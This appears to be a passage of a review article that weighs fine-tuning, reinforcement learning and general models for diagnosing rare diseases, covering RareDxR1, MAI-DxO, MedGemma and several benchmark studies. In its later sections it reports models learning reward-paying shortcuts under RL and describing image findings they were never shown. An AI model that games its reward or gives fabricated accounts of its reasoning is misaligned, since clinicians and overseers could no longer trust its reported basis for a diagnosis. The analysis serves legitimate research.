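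Jiang and colleagues attach most importance to the results on diseases with no training cases, which they take as confirmation that the model has learned a general logic of diagnosis. The difference in top-1 recall, 15 correct answers against 10, could easily be chance. The difference in top-10 recall, 26 against 15, is more convincing. But "unseen" means only that the training data included no patient cases of the disease. The questions and answers of the first stage came from databases that aim to cover rare diseases in general, so the model had probably been trained on descriptions of many of these 52 patients' diseases.

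None of these differences isolates the effect of fine-tuning, because Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-14B, not DeepSeek-R1. DeepSeek-R1 differs from RareDxR1 in size, pretraining and later training, and it was also the teacher model. The right comparison is with Qwen3-14B before fine-tuning, but the paper reports that only for all test cases together, where top-1 recall rose from 32.68% to 55.46%. Qwen3-14B started more than 11 points below DeepSeek-R1 overall, so RareDxR1's lead of 2.4 points over DeepSeek-R1 on scarce diseases may reflect a much larger gain over Qwen3-14B. Most of the gain may instead have been on frequent diseases, and the published figures don't show which is the case.

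DeepSeek-R1 did not learn from this training set, yet it too did worst on the diseases that were absent from it and best on the frequent ones. Part of the difference in accuracy between frequent and scarce diseases therefore exists before fine-tuning. Diseases with many case reports are probably better known and more often discussed in the text on which language models train, and some may also be easier to recognise.

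The improvement carried over only partly to a test on 590 hospital records, where the Qwen3 version's top-1 recall rose from 40.34% to 48.98%, a gain of 8.6 points, compared with 22.8 on RareArena. Much of what the model learned was apparently specific to published case reports or to the diseases in them. The version built on DeepSeek-Distill also improved on common diseases, from 27.76% to 35.73%, despite specialising in rare ones.

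### More cases for the same model

Chen and colleagues ran the most direct test of scarcity in this group, because they changed the supply of cases while keeping the base model the same. They used a 14-billion-parameter model for these experiments instead of their main model, RaDaR, which has 32 billion.

Real cases covered only 3.5% of the diseases that affect fewer than one person in a million, so the researchers made artificial ones. They had language models turn the list of symptoms that the Orphanet database gives for a disease into a patient's story. Adding these cases raised the coverage to 32.84%.

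Adding artificial cases to the real ones improved accuracy most for diseases with no real training cases, where it rose by 7.31 percentage points. Accuracy also rose steadily as the number of artificial cases increased from 1 to 30 per disease, though each doubling gave only a small improvement. The trend follows a power law with an exponent of 0.082, so doubling the number of cases raises accuracy by about 6% of its current value. On records from outside hospitals, the exponent was 0.056, or about 4% per doubling.

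A model trained only on artificial cases scored 39.08%, slightly above the 37.58% of one trained only on real cases. Missing links between diseases and their signs may therefore be a bigger problem than a shortage of real patients. Developers can supply those links from textbooks if they present the information as cases. *A Specialized Large Language Model for Clinical Reasoning and Diagnosis* (2025) takes a similar approach, combining 35,722 reference entries on 6,820 rare diseases with 30,101 case reports.

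However, accuracy also improved over the base model on diseases for which Chen and colleagues could not make artificial cases because Orphanet lists no symptoms. Training on other diseases must account for some of that improvement, so a lack of examples of the disease itself can't fully explain the earlier failures.

The results of Lu, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Med-R3*, point the same way. They argue that SFT makes models memorise shortcuts, and trained their own model with RL and a search tool. For comparison, they also fine-tuned each base model by SFT on reasoning examples from the same data. These are the scores on RareArena's confirmation cases:

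| Base model | Before training | SFT | RL with search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 41.85% | 44.83% | 57.34% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 32.17% | 53.45% | 63.02% |
| Qwen3-8B | 36.54% | 64.21% | 75.62% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 43.17% | 75.27% | 77.94% |

SFT improved every model, and it improved the largest one nearly as much as RL with search did. That is hard to reconcile with the claim that SFT mostly teaches shortcuts, although the test cases came from the same collection as some of the training cases.

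But the scarcity view doesn't explain the size of these gains either. Only 429 of the roughly 10,500 training questions came from RareArena, enough to cover at most about a tenth of its diseases. The models probably improved mainly by learning to work through open-ended cases or to use reference material, since the reasoning examples included searches of medical literature. If so, the base models already had, or could look up, much of the knowledge they seemed to lack.

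Missing information about the patient also limits accuracy. RaDaR had the right disease among its five suggestions in 42.53% of screening cases and 70.34% of confirmation cases. The two sets contain different patients, but much of the gap presumably comes from test results that the screening cases leave out, such as genetic results, which more training examples could not replace.

Even with the artificial cases, RaDaR's training data leave out nearly 2,000 rare diseases, because no database records their signs.

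## The case for general models over narrow fine-tuning

Developers can fine-tune a model on rare diseases only with material they can find or write. Some researchers therefore question whether developers should fine-tune for diagnosis at all. They argue that a strong general model has already learned something about most diseases and can look up much of the rest if it has search, tools and medical references. They think narrow fine-tuning adds little and may weaken the general abilities needed for unusual cases.

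*Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) supports this view by comparing general models with specialised clinical assistants. But these commercial assistants differ from general models in more than their training, so comparing a medical model with its own base model is a better test of what fine-tuning does.

### Medical models and their base models

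In *Med-CMR*, Gong, Ji and colleagues (2025) tested 18 models on 20,653 questions they wrote about images from published case reports and research articles. Four were medical models: two sizes of MedGemma, which Google built from Gemma 3, and two of Lingshu, built from Qwen2.5-VL. The multiple-choice questions had five options. Another language model marked the open-ended answers out of 100, mainly on whether they described the image accurately and reached the right conclusion.

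| Base model → medical model | Multiple choice, all | Multiple choice, long tail | Open-ended score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-4B → MedGemma-4B | 25.98% → 14.90% | 23.74% → 14.00% | 28.10 → 32.10 |
| Gemma3-27B → MedGemma-27B | 37.07% → 28.91% | 33.62% → 25.92% | 35.36 → 31.49 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B → Lingshu-7B | 31.06% → 27.26% | 28.15% → 23.86% | 33.96 → 40.91 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B → Lingshu-32B | 33.36% → 30.47% | 29.60% → 27.08% | 41.22 → 43.02 |

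All four medical models did worse than their base models on multiple choice, and three of the four did better on open-ended questions.

To find out why, the researchers read 300 multiple-choice questions that one of the two larger base models answered correctly and its medical version got wrong. Often the medical model was reasoning toward the right diagnosis but missed a small visual detail. In other cases it matched a few striking features to a typical disease and ignored the rest of the case. This second error would be especially harmful with rare diseases, which can look like a common disease apart from one or two details. Gong and colleagues conclude that medical fine-tuning weakened the models' general reasoning. But they did not read the questions that only the medical model got right, so they can't say whether the base models make the same mistakes on those.

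The question format probably accounts for part of the loss. MedGemma-4B scored 14.90%, below the 20% expected from guessing, which a lack of knowledge alone would not explain. Software extracted the answers from the models' output and may have missed some that MedGemma-4B gave in an unexpected form. The researchers also rewrote 500 multiple-choice questions that had favoured the general models, removing the options. Lingshu-32B then scored higher than its base model, though MedGemma-27B still scored lower than its own. Lingshu-32B may therefore have lost some skill at choosing between options but little medical knowledge.

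The long-tail questions were the hardest category, and GPT-5, the best model tested, answered only 55.19% of them correctly. But for both of the larger medical models, fine-tuning lowered accuracy less on these questions than in five of the other six categories.

### Where medical tuning helped

The *MedGemma Technical Report* (2025), from the model's developers, reports the opposite result. MedGemma beats the Gemma 3 model of the same size on every medical text test, and by a wide margin on classifying X-rays, tissue slides, skin photographs and eye images. The developers chose these types of image because they were the most common in MedGemma's training data. *Lost in the Hype* (2026), a study of why medical models classify images badly, puts that data at about 33 million image–text pairs, 32.5 million of them patches of tissue slides. The report's results are compatible with those in *Med-CMR*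 if medical training helps most with images like those it included. Training on that scale is also hardly narrow, so MedGemma's losses in *Med-CMR* may not be good evidence of how a model fine-tuned on a few thousand scans would perform.

Google had seen mixed results with an earlier medical version of Gemini. *Advancing Multimodal Medical Capabilities of Gemini* (2024) reports that the tuned model correctly classified 96.4% of images without hard exudates (fatty deposits in the retina) as negative. This rate, called specificity, was 39.0% for the untuned Gemini Ultra. But the tuned model classified most cases as negative for three other signs, including the growth of abnormal blood vessels. Too few positive examples in training can cause this, but so can other faults.

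The choice of training data also mattered for LLaVA-Med, a medical version of the general model LLaVA. *Medical-Checklist* (2026) reports that the model scored 59.52% on a test of image comprehension, and 65.07% after training on the test's style of instruction. Adding questions about pathology images raised the score to 69.72%, while adding radiology questions instead left it below 65.07%.

*End-to-End Agentic RAG System Training for Traceable Diagnostic Reasoning* (2025) has evidence both for and against fine-tuning on rare diseases. Supervised fine-tuning improved accuracy on familiar kinds of case but often reduced it on a group of rare disease patients, as critics of fine-tuning would expect. But the paper's own system, Deep-DxSearch, beat GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 on rare diseases after its developers used reinforcement learning to teach a model to search for evidence and similar cases.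 Jiang's fine-tuned RareDxR1 also beat the much larger DeepSeek-R1. Search and fine-tuning can therefore be combined, and a model may need training to search well.

### MAI-DxO

The best-known result for general models on difficult cases comes from Microsoft's MAI-DxO. The system prompts an existing language model, rather than a diagnostic model of its own, to act as a panel of five doctors. Together they rank the possible diagnoses, choose tests, look for contrary evidence, limit costs and check the output for errors.

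Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025), in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, built the test from 304 consecutive cases that the *New England Journal of Medicine* had published between 2017 and 2025:

1. The system, or a physician, reads a summary of two or three sentences.
2. It asks questions and orders tests. A second language model holds the full published case and reveals only the findings requested. If the article does not mention a test, this model invents a result that fits the case.
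3. It commits to one diagnosis, without a list of options. A third model compares this with the published diagnosis on a five-point scale, and a score of 4 or 5 counts as correct.

Physicians checked both supporting models. They reviewed 508 of the second model's replies, flagged eight as possible problems and found none that gave away the diagnosis. They also graded 112 diagnoses themselves and disagreed with the third model's grades on five, four of which they thought were too strict.

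Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) gives an accuracy of 83% for MAI-DxO, compared with 36% for generalist physicians who could use reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, accuracy was 80% for MAI-DxO and 47% for the physicians. The study appeared in *Science* in October 2026.

The physicians' access to references addresses one criticism of the 2025 preprint, in which 21 generalists scored 20%. In *AI vs doctors*, Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025) objected that those physicians could not consult textbooks or colleagues. Physicians without references scored 22% in the new version, according to the Korean news report *"의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* (박, 2026), so references account for 14 points of the original gap. The choice of physicians remains a problem. Specialists or teams usually handle such cases, but the study included no specialists,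 as the Chinese technology site IT之家 notes in *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026). The 47-point lead is therefore probably larger than the lead over the care these patients would actually receive.

Much of MAI-DxO's accuracy comes from the general model it directs. In the preprint, OpenAI's o3 scored 78.6% on its own and 79.9% within MAI-DxO. MAI-DxO did, however, cut the average cost of tests and visits from $7,850 to $2,397 per case, and a more expensive setting of it scored 85.5%. The older GPT-4o scored only 49.3% on its own. IT之家 reports that much of the improvement in the *Science* data likewise came from stronger base models, and that GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 did best. This is good evidence that progress in general models can raise diagnostic accuracy without diagnostic fine-tuning.

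The Microsoft study is weaker evidence that fine-tuning is unnecessary. It compared general models with physicians and with each other, so it can't show whether a fine-tuned model would have done better. MAI-DxO also receives scan results in words after someone else has read the scan, whereas many fine-tuned models are built to do that reading. The 83% figure covers common as well as rare diseases, with diagnoses ranging from COVID-19 pneumonia to a newborn's low blood sugar caused by a tumour.

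### Whether the models had already read the cases

A model whose pretraining data included a case report may recall the diagnosis instead of working it out. This is a serious possibility for both the *New England Journal of Medicine* cases, which are published with their answers, and *Med-CMR*, which also draws on published reports.

Nori and colleagues kept the 56 newest of the 304 cases, from 2024 and 2025, out of development, partly to check for memorisation. Many of these appeared after the tested models' training data ended. This check is weaker for newer models, because a model released in 2026 may have trained on all 304 cases.

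The emergency cases are a better test of whether the models rely on memorised cases. They came from MIMIC-IV-ED, a research database of hospital records, so the models are less likely to have been trained on articles about them. MAI-DxO still led the physicians by 33 points, which memorised journal cases could hardly explain. But these cases were more typical, so the result doesn't show how much of the accuracy on unusual cases depends on recall.

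Memorisation could also affect the comparison of base and medical models. Both have the same pretraining, but fine-tuning may make a model forget particular articles it had memorised. If so, a medical model could score lower on published cases without being worse at diagnosing new patients. No result described here tests this.

### Patients with no diagnosis

Unsolved cases avoid most of this problem because there is no published answer for a model to have memorized. In a June 2026 *NEJM AI* study, researchers from Boston Children's Hospital, Harvard and OpenAI gave 376 such cases to o3 Deep Research, a general model that can search the literature. OpenAI's *Using AI to help physicians diagnose rare genetic diseases affecting children* (2026) describes the method. For each patient, the model received standard symptom terms, some clinical notes and a filtered table of genetic variants, and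 had to propose a cause and justify it. At least two researchers reviewed each proposal. They counted a diagnosis only after a certified laboratory confirmed the variant and the clinical team informed the family.

| Patients | Confirmed diagnoses | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Early psychosis | 2 of 15 | 13.3% |
| Neurodevelopmental conditions | 10 of 100 | 10.0% |
| Neuromuscular disease | 4 of 61 | 6.6% |
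| Sudden unexpected death in childhood | 2 of 200 | 1.0% |
| All patients | 18 of 376 | 4.8% |

One of the 18 was Kyra, whose muscle weakness began when she was nine. Shortly before her 28th birthday, she learned that she had a form of myofibrillar myopathy. ABC News' *AI model helps some patients get diagnoses after years of uncertainty* (2026) cites a count of only 60 published cases of her disease. In another patient, a child, the model inferred from a run of poor-quality readings and the child's symptoms that a piece of chromosome 22 was missing, although the data did not list the deletion. Further sequencing confirmed it.

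Seven of the 18 diagnoses were rediscoveries, which someone had already made elsewhere but which were missing from the researchers' records. The other 11, or 2.9% of the cases, were new. The rediscoveries are still evidence in the model's favour, since it reached the same diagnoses without being given them.

The study had no comparison group, so a team of experts without the model might have found some of the same answers. OpenAI notes that other reanalyses of heavily reviewed cases also solve a single-digit percentage of them, because geneticists keep linking new genes to diseases. The researchers also did not measure how much time reviewers spent on wrong proposals. The study does show that a general model with search can find diagnoses that specialists had missed, some of them involving variants that public databases already listed as harmful. In those cases the difficulty was connecting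 the patient to known facts, and fine-tuning on more patients would not obviously have helped.

Vanderbilt University Medical Center reports that, in a study of the US Undiagnosed Diseases Network, two language models reached the diagnosis in 13.3% and 10.0% of cases, compared with 5.6% for earlier clinical review. Medical knowledge gained since that review may have helped the models.

Systems built for rare diseases have also had successes. DeepRare, an agent system that Zhao and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2026, ranks likely diseases and cites its evidence. It accepts free text, standard symptom terms or genetic data and covers 3,134 diseases, according to *The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026). Ten specialists checked its references in 180 cases, with three specialists per case, and rated them 95.4% accurate on average. That figure covers only the references, and a system can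 cite sound papers while ranking the wrong disease first. ThinkRare, an algorithm from a children's hospital in Ontario, searches for patients with unsuspected rare diseases. JMIR, a medical publisher, credits it with 21 new diagnoses.

### Shortcuts in general models

*The Illusion of Readiness* (Gu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) found that general models take shortcuts too, although they should be largely free of them if fine-tuning were the cause. The stress test, which *Nature Medicine* published in June 2026, covers GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, o4-mini, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-VL2. The paper also comes from Microsoft and shares two authors with the MAI-DxO preprint.

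The researchers selected 175 journal quiz questions that clinicians agreed no one could answer without the image. Many were little more than "What is the diagnosis?" GPT-5 answered 66.28% correctly with the image and 37.71% without it. Guessing would give 20%. The researchers then replaced the wrong options with options from unrelated questions, and GPT-5's accuracy without the image fell to 20%. Its advantage over guessing must therefore have come from the original set of options. It may have memorised the set along with its answer, or used the way the wrong options related to the right one.

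Reordering the answer options also lowered GPT-5's accuracy without the image to 32.00%, a drop of only ten questions. When the image was included, reordering raised accuracy by eight questions, which the researchers think may be chance. The drop is more persuasive because it appeared in the other models too.

Gu and colleagues took 40 questions and replaced each image with one that matched a wrong option, which made that option correct. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%. A model that kept its old answers would have scored close to zero, so GPT-5 used the image in about half the cases. Some of the new images may also have been harder to read.

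The models also invented reasoning. In one type of failure, a model picked the right answer and described visual signs in an image it had not been given. Some of the printed explanations came from asking GPT-5 to justify an answer afterwards, so they don't show how it chose that answer. Even so, a convincing description is poor evidence that a model has used the image.

Defenders of general models can reply that this test is out of date, because GPT-5 was nearly a year old when *Nature Medicine* published the results and OpenAI has since moved on to the GPT-6 series. Gu and colleagues did find modest improvement across generations under their stricter conditions. However, the newer models were worse at declining to answer when images were missing. GPT-4o usually declined, as a doctor would want, which is why it scored only 3.4% on the 175 questions without images.

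Among later models, GPT-5.4 scored almost as well on exam questions after Wang and colleagues removed the length cue. GPT-6 Sol did much worse on Madrid-García's written cases than on exam questions, though the cases were also harder. Neither result shows whether these models still guess when the image is missing, since Wang's team withheld images only from open models. The evidence in favour of general models is also limited because it comes from older models. The Boston study used o3, and the base models in *Med-CMR* date from 2025 or earlier.

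## Does reinforcement learning avoid the shortcuts?

The 2025 papers in favour of RL did not test whether it makes a model depend less on irrelevant cues. Newer studies give little support to the idea that RL avoids shortcuts. They have compared SFT and RL on X-rays from other hospitals, measured how much RL-trained models use the image, and planted cues in the RL training data.

### Gains at one hospital and losses at another

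In December 2025, Berger and colleagues reported training MedGemma-4B on chest X-rays from a Boston hospital, first with SFT on 2,000 images with rationales and then with RL on 1,000 other images. During RL, the model wrote four answers per image. The simpler of two rewards was the number of findings that appeared in both the answer and the labels, divided by the number that appeared in either. If the labels were edema and pneumonia and the model listed edema and fracture, the reward was one third. A more complex reward, with heavier penalties for wrongly naming common findings, did no better.

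Before RL, the researchers had to choose a format for the SFT answers. They tested four formats on MedGemma and on a general model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, using 500 held-out images from the training hospital.

| SFT answer format | MedGemma micro-F1 | MedGemma macro-F1 | Qwen micro-F1 | Qwen macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 0.461 | 0.241 | 0.249 | 0.080 |
| Short free reasoning, then labels | 0.415 | 0.253 | 0.200 | 0.131 |
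| Long narrative, then labels | 0.376 | 0.180 | 0.264 | 0.075 |
| 12-step checklist, then labels | 0.293 | 0.139 | 0.371 | 0.208 |

The checklist came last on both scores for MedGemma and first on both for Qwen. Berger and colleagues think MedGemma's medical pretraining makes the checklist unnecessary, while Qwen needs the guidance. But MedGemma without fine-tuning, given the best of nine prompts, scored 0.524 and 0.270 on the same images. SFT therefore made MedGemma worse on this test in every format, so the ranking of its formats partly reflects which one lowered performance least.

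They continued with the free-reasoning version because of its macro-F1. The next table shows macro-F1 on 518 images from Stanford's CheXpert collection and 488 from the NIH. The Stanford images have labels for 14 findings, and the NIH images have labels for nine of those. The middle column averages the published Stanford scores over only those nine.

| MedGemma-4B | CheXpert, 14 findings | CheXpert, 9 shared findings | NIH, 9 findings |
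|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0.362 | 0.302 | 0.243 |
| After SFT | 0.282 | 0.264 | 0.299 |
| After SFT and RL | 0.346 | 0.274 | 0.243 |

RL raised the CheXpert score by 23% and lowered the NIH score by 19%, the reverse of what we would expect if RL generalizes. Berger and colleagues suggest that RL taught the model a labelling convention. The Boston collection and Stanford's CheXpert share definitions of findings and rules for uncertain ones, while the NIH used a different labelling method. A model that had learned when the shared rules assign a label, rather than what the finding looks like, would score higher on CheXpert and lower on the NIH data.

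The detailed scores don't fit this explanation very well. On the nine shared findings, the gain at Stanford is only 0.010, compared with 0.064 on the full set. About two thirds of the full gain comes from one finding, lung opacity, where the score rose from 0.161 to 0.743. MedGemma had scored 0.748 on it before any fine-tuning, so RL mostly restored what had been lost in SFT. A learned convention should also help at the hospital that supplied the training images, but there RL raised macro-F1 only from 0.253 to 0.258, and micro-F1 fell from 0.415 to 0.391.

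The decline on the NIH images is more consistent, with lower scores on seven of the nine findings. However, most of SFT's earlier lead over the untuned model came from collapsed lungs, where the untuned model scored zero and the SFT version scored 0.416. With fewer than 500 images and no published margins of error, a few cases of an uncommon finding could change the average noticeably.

The experiment also can't separate the effect of RL from that of additional training, because no version was trained by RL alone and none continued SFT on the extra 1,000 images. Berger and colleagues argue that RL itself is at fault, because NVIDIA's much better-resourced NV-Reason-CXR-3B fell even further, from 0.755 on CheXpert to 0.297 on the NIH images. But 0.297 is practically the same as the best NIH score in their own experiment, so NVIDIA's model lost its lead over the SFT model on the NIH images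 but did no worse there.

Other medical comparisons favour RL. *ChestPheNoT* (2026) trains models to extract findings from the text of X-ray reports. Adding RL after SFT changed micro-F1 by no more than 0.3 points on reports from the training source and raised it by 1.5 to 2.9 points on 200 NIH reports, though the margin of error for the largest model's gain just includes zero. *Med-Scout* (2026) trains models to judge spatial relations in medical images. SFT did about as well as RL on the project's own test, but only RL brought consistent gains on six outside benchmarks. RL can therefore help or hurt on data from elsewhere, and none of these results shows which cue a model used.

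### Answers within reach

Jeddi, Shaban and colleagues (2026), in *When Does RL Help Medical VLMs?*, asked whether RL teaches a vision-language model anything new. Besides the accuracy of the model's single most likely answer, they measured Pass@K, the probability that at least one of *K* sampled answers is right. If each answer to a question is right with probability *p*, independently of the others,

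Pass@K = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*

A model with a 10% chance of giving the right answer on each attempt has an 81% chance of giving it at least once in 16 attempts (its Pass@16). The model can produce the right answer, although it will usually give a wrong one. If its chance on each attempt is zero, more attempts won't help.

They turned the 12 tasks in MedMNIST into multiple-choice questions and tested three relatives of Qwen2.5-VL-7B: the base model, OctoMed (trained by SFT on a large medical collection) and QoQ-Med (trained by RL). These are the accuracies of single answers on three of the tasks:

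| Task | Base model | OctoMed (SFT) | QoQ-Med (RL) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of blood cell | 13.16% | 76.00% | 13.95% |
| Retinal disease on OCT | 32.62% | 82.78% | 28.72% |
| Pneumonia on X-ray | 50.53% | 86.00% | 62.41% |

OctoMed also had a higher Pass@K across tasks, while QoQ-Med's was often lower than the base model's. Jeddi and colleagues conclude that SFT widens the range of questions a model can answer, and that RL makes it answer correctly more often on questions it could already answer.

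SFT sometimes helped without improving the model's vision. On the blood cells, the base model did no better than guessing, yet a simple classifier trained on its image features was right 96.19% of the time. The classifier scored the same on OctoMed's features. The base model could already distinguish the cells but could not match them to the right answer option, and SFT seems to have taught it to do that.

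OctoMed and QoQ-Med come from different developers and were trained on different data, so the table can't isolate the effect of the training method. The researchers provide better evidence about RL by also running it themselves on three tasks, starting from both the base model and OctoMed. Accuracy rose on the trained task and often on closely related tasks, such as those showing the same organs from another angle. Accuracy hardly changed on other types of image, and Pass@16 sometimes fell, particularly when RL had started from the base model.

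Their rule for developers follows from this:

1. Measure Pass@K on a small set of cases like those the model will face.
2. If it is below a chosen threshold, use SFT on closely related examples.
3. If it is above the threshold, use RL, and check that Pass@K does not collapse.

After reinforcement learning on 8,000 questions, OctoMed's average score over six medical benchmarks rose from 62.16% to 64.91%. The experiment did not test further supervised fine-tuning on the same questions, which might have done as well.

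Under the rule, SFT should come first for diseases that a model almost never names, which agrees with the larger gain from SFT in Jiang's RareDxR1. But Pass@K can exaggerate what a model knows when there are few options. On a two-option question, 16 random guesses would almost certainly include the right answer. Pass@K also counts a right answer regardless of the cue that produced it, so a diagnosis that seems within the model's reach may depend on a shortcut.

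### Higher accuracy, less use of the image

Whether RL-trained models look at the image is the subject of Zafar, Murali and Vashist (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*. They compared Qwen2.5-VL-7B with two RL-trained versions of it, one trained on about 23,000 medical questions without images and one on questions with images from PMC-VQA. Each model answered 100 questions from each of four benchmarks three times: with the correct image, with a plain grey one, and with an image from another question. Three of their measures matter most here:

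- The visual reliance score is accuracy with the correct image minus accuracy with the swapped one.
- Image sensitivity is the share of answers that change when the image is swapped, whether or not they were right.
- The hallucinated visual reasoning rate is the share of responses in which the model describes something in the image but gives the same answer after the swap.

| Model | Accuracy | Visual reliance | Image sensitivity | Hallucinated visual reasoning |
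|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 56.5% | 0.127 | 48.2% | 38% |
| RL on text questions | 56.2% | 0.105 | 50.0% | 40% |
| RL on questions with images | 58.8% | 0.100 | 39.8% | 43% |

Training on images made the model slightly more accurate and less responsive to the image. The effect was clearest on PMC-VQA, whose training questions the model had seen. Its accuracy rose from 50% to 57% with the correct image, but from 29% to 48% with the grey image and from 25% to 44% with a swapped one. Even with 100 questions, a rise of 19 points is unlikely to be chance. RL had taught the model to do much better without the relevant image, but the experiment doesn't show whether it did so through medical knowledge or through patterns in the questions and options.

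A negative reliance score means a model does better with the wrong image than with the right one. This happened on PathVQA, a benchmark of pathology images, where the text-trained model scored 56% with the correct images and 65% with swapped ones, a reliance of −0.09. The 95% interval runs from −0.21 to 0.05, so the result is compatible with the image making no difference. Cohere Labs Community's *When AI Doctors "See" What Isn't There*, the researchers' own account for general readers, reads too much into the result when it says the correct image had become a distraction. The untuned model's reliance score on PathVQA was exactly zero, which suggests the problem lies partly in the benchmark.

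Image sensitivity is also hard to interpret. An answer can stay the same after an image swap because it is right for both images, as may happen with the many yes-or-no questions, or because the model has become less erratic. Zafar and colleagues write that such unchanged answers "ignore image content entirely". On VQA-RAD, a radiology benchmark, the image-trained model's sensitivity fell from 43% to 29% while its reliance score rose from 0.09 to 0.17. The researchers interpret this as a better text shortcut, but the model could equally be changing its answers less often and with better reason.

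The study shows that a rise in accuracy after RL is poor evidence of better image reading. It included no SFT version, so it can't show that RL weakens the use of images more than SFT would.

The effect of RL also depends on the training questions. In *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?*, Singla, Garg and colleagues (2026) wrote questions about everyday images, charts and documents that open models could answer correctly only 1% to 9% of the time without the image. RL on these questions made a small model more accurate, including on images from other sources. In medicine, *MedLVR* (2026) added supervision from image regions that experts had marked. Replacing the image with a blank one lowered the model's accuracy on PMC-VQA by 19.2 points, compared with 14.5 points for a model trained on the same data without the method. RL need not weaken a model's use of the image if the model needs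 the image to earn the reward, or has direct help in finding the relevant part of it.

### How a reward pays for a shortcut

Suppose a scanner mark agrees with the diagnosis in 90% of training cases, and the model can recognise the disease itself in 75%. If a correct answer scores one point, answers based on the mark average 0.90 points and answers based on the disease average 0.75. RL makes higher-scoring answers more probable, so it trains the model to follow the mark. SFT does too, because following the mark lowers the loss. If most of the rare diseases are among the 10% of cases where the mark points to the wrong diagnosis, a model trained by either method can miss them with little effect on its average reward or loss.

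Some advocates of RL accept that it can produce shortcut learning. Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Improving Medical Visual Reinforcement Fine-Tuning via Perception and Reasoning Augmentation* that RL-trained vision models are "prone to shortcut learning" without prior knowledge or supervised reasoning.

*Of Chains and Gains* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated it with planted cues. The researchers used RL to train Qwen2.5-VL-7B to rate the technical quality of photographs and added a cue to the text of each prompt. One cue was a statement that the photograph came from a good or a bad source. Another was a neutral sentence that appeared either eight times or once. In one training run the cue matched the human rating for about 90% of the images, and in a control run they shuffled the cues. The table shows how well the model's ratings agreed with people's on new images, where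 1 means the same ranking and 0 means no relation.

| Cue | Training | Cue matches rating | Cue removed | Cue reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good or bad source | Matched | 0.881 | 0.781 | −0.027 |
| Good or bad source | Shuffled | 0.823 | 0.821 | 0.819 |
| Repeated sentence | Matched | 0.891 | 0.827 | 0.594 |
| Repeated sentence | Shuffled | 0.822 | 0.823 | 0.825 |

Both runs used the same training images, in the same order and with the same settings, so the link between cue and rating must have caused the difference. Zech and colleagues obtained the same kind of evidence for hospitals and pneumonia.

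Before training, the base model already gave higher ratings to photographs that supposedly came from a good source. RL with a shuffled cue removed this tendency almost completely, which is a point in RL's favour. It may help explain what Fu, Bao and colleagues (2025) found in *Correlation or Causation*, a study of models on mathematics and logic. They inserted hints such as "I think the answer is" followed by a wrong answer, and replaced the models' reasoning with random text. In RL-trained models, the answer depended more on the reasoning and less on such hints than in models trained by SFT on another model's reasoning. RL discourages following a misleading hint because doing so earns no reward, but it does reward relying on a scanner mark that usually agrees with the diagnosis.

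RL can also reward a needless step on the way to a correct answer. In *Spurious Tool Use* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a language model learned to answer factual questions with web search and mathematical ones with a code tool. When the factual training questions carried a tag resembling a web index, the trained model searched the web for 40.1% of school mathematics problems with the tag and 0.9% of those without it. The reward depended only on the final answer, so it did not penalize needless searches. Tags on the mathematics questions had no comparable effect, perhaps because the model never learned that task well.

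For uncommon conditions, the details of GRPO create further problems. When a share *q* of the sampled answers to a question is correct and the reward is simply right or wrong, each correct answer has an advantage of

√((1 − *q*) / *q*)

In GRPO, a correct answer has an advantage of 1 if half the answers in its group are correct. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) gives the example of a group in which only one answer in 16 is correct, which raises the advantage to 3.87. The algorithm therefore reinforces a correct answer most strongly when the model rarely gives it, whether the answer came from sound reasoning or a lucky guess. Wu and colleagues criticized supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on similar grounds.

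Common conditions still dominate training. *TARS* (2026) notes that GRPO samples questions uniformly from the training set, so frequent classes contribute more often and nothing compensates for rare classes that the model recognises poorly. *Structured Prompt Optimization Advances Globally and Locally Interpretable Learning from Complex Text* (2026) found that RL without balanced classes over-predicted the majority class and collapsed on data from the MIMIC hospital database.

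### The experiment that would settle it

Most comparisons also give RL more to learn from, because RL usually generates several answers to each question while SFT sees one. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, corrected for this with models trained on mathematics and tested on twelve other kinds of reasoning task. With one correct solution per question, SFT did worse than RL on the other tasks. When they gave SFT as many sampled solutions as RL had used, about 138,000 including wrong ones, it did as well as RL. With a mixture of solutions from two models, SFT did better than RL.

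That is strong evidence against a fixed rule that RL generalises and SFT memorises. It is less clear that SFT could have achieved the result alone, because 90% of the best mixture came from a model already trained with RL. The order of training also matters, but the findings conflict. According to the survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), some studies found that SFT impairs later RL, while another traced some of the reported advantages of other methods over SFT followed by RL to bugs in the training software.

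A decisive medical experiment would combine Hou's matched data with Li's planted cues:

1. Take one base model and one set of labelled X-rays that covers both common and rare diseases. Add a small mark to the images. In one copy of the data the mark agrees with a particular common diagnosis 90% of the time, and in a control copy it is random.
2. Train separate models on each copy by SFT and by RL, with the same number of sampled answers and the same computing budget. The SFT answers should come from the base model itself, so that neither method borrows from a stronger teacher or from earlier RL. A third group could learn from labels alone, as most image classifiers do.
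3. Test every model on new images with the mark in agreement, removed and reversed. For each method, the reliance on the shortcut is how much further accuracy falls between agreement and reversal after training on the linked copy than after training on the control copy.
4. Report the results separately for diseases with no training cases, a few and many, with several hundred test cases in each group. The 52 cases of unseen diseases in Jiang's study would be too few to detect a difference of ten points reliably.

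If RL avoids shortcuts, RL models should lose much less performance than SFT models when the mark is reversed. If the shortcut harms recognition of rare diseases in particular, models trained on the control copy should recognise them clearly better than models trained on the linked copy.

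## Does training on written reasoning help?

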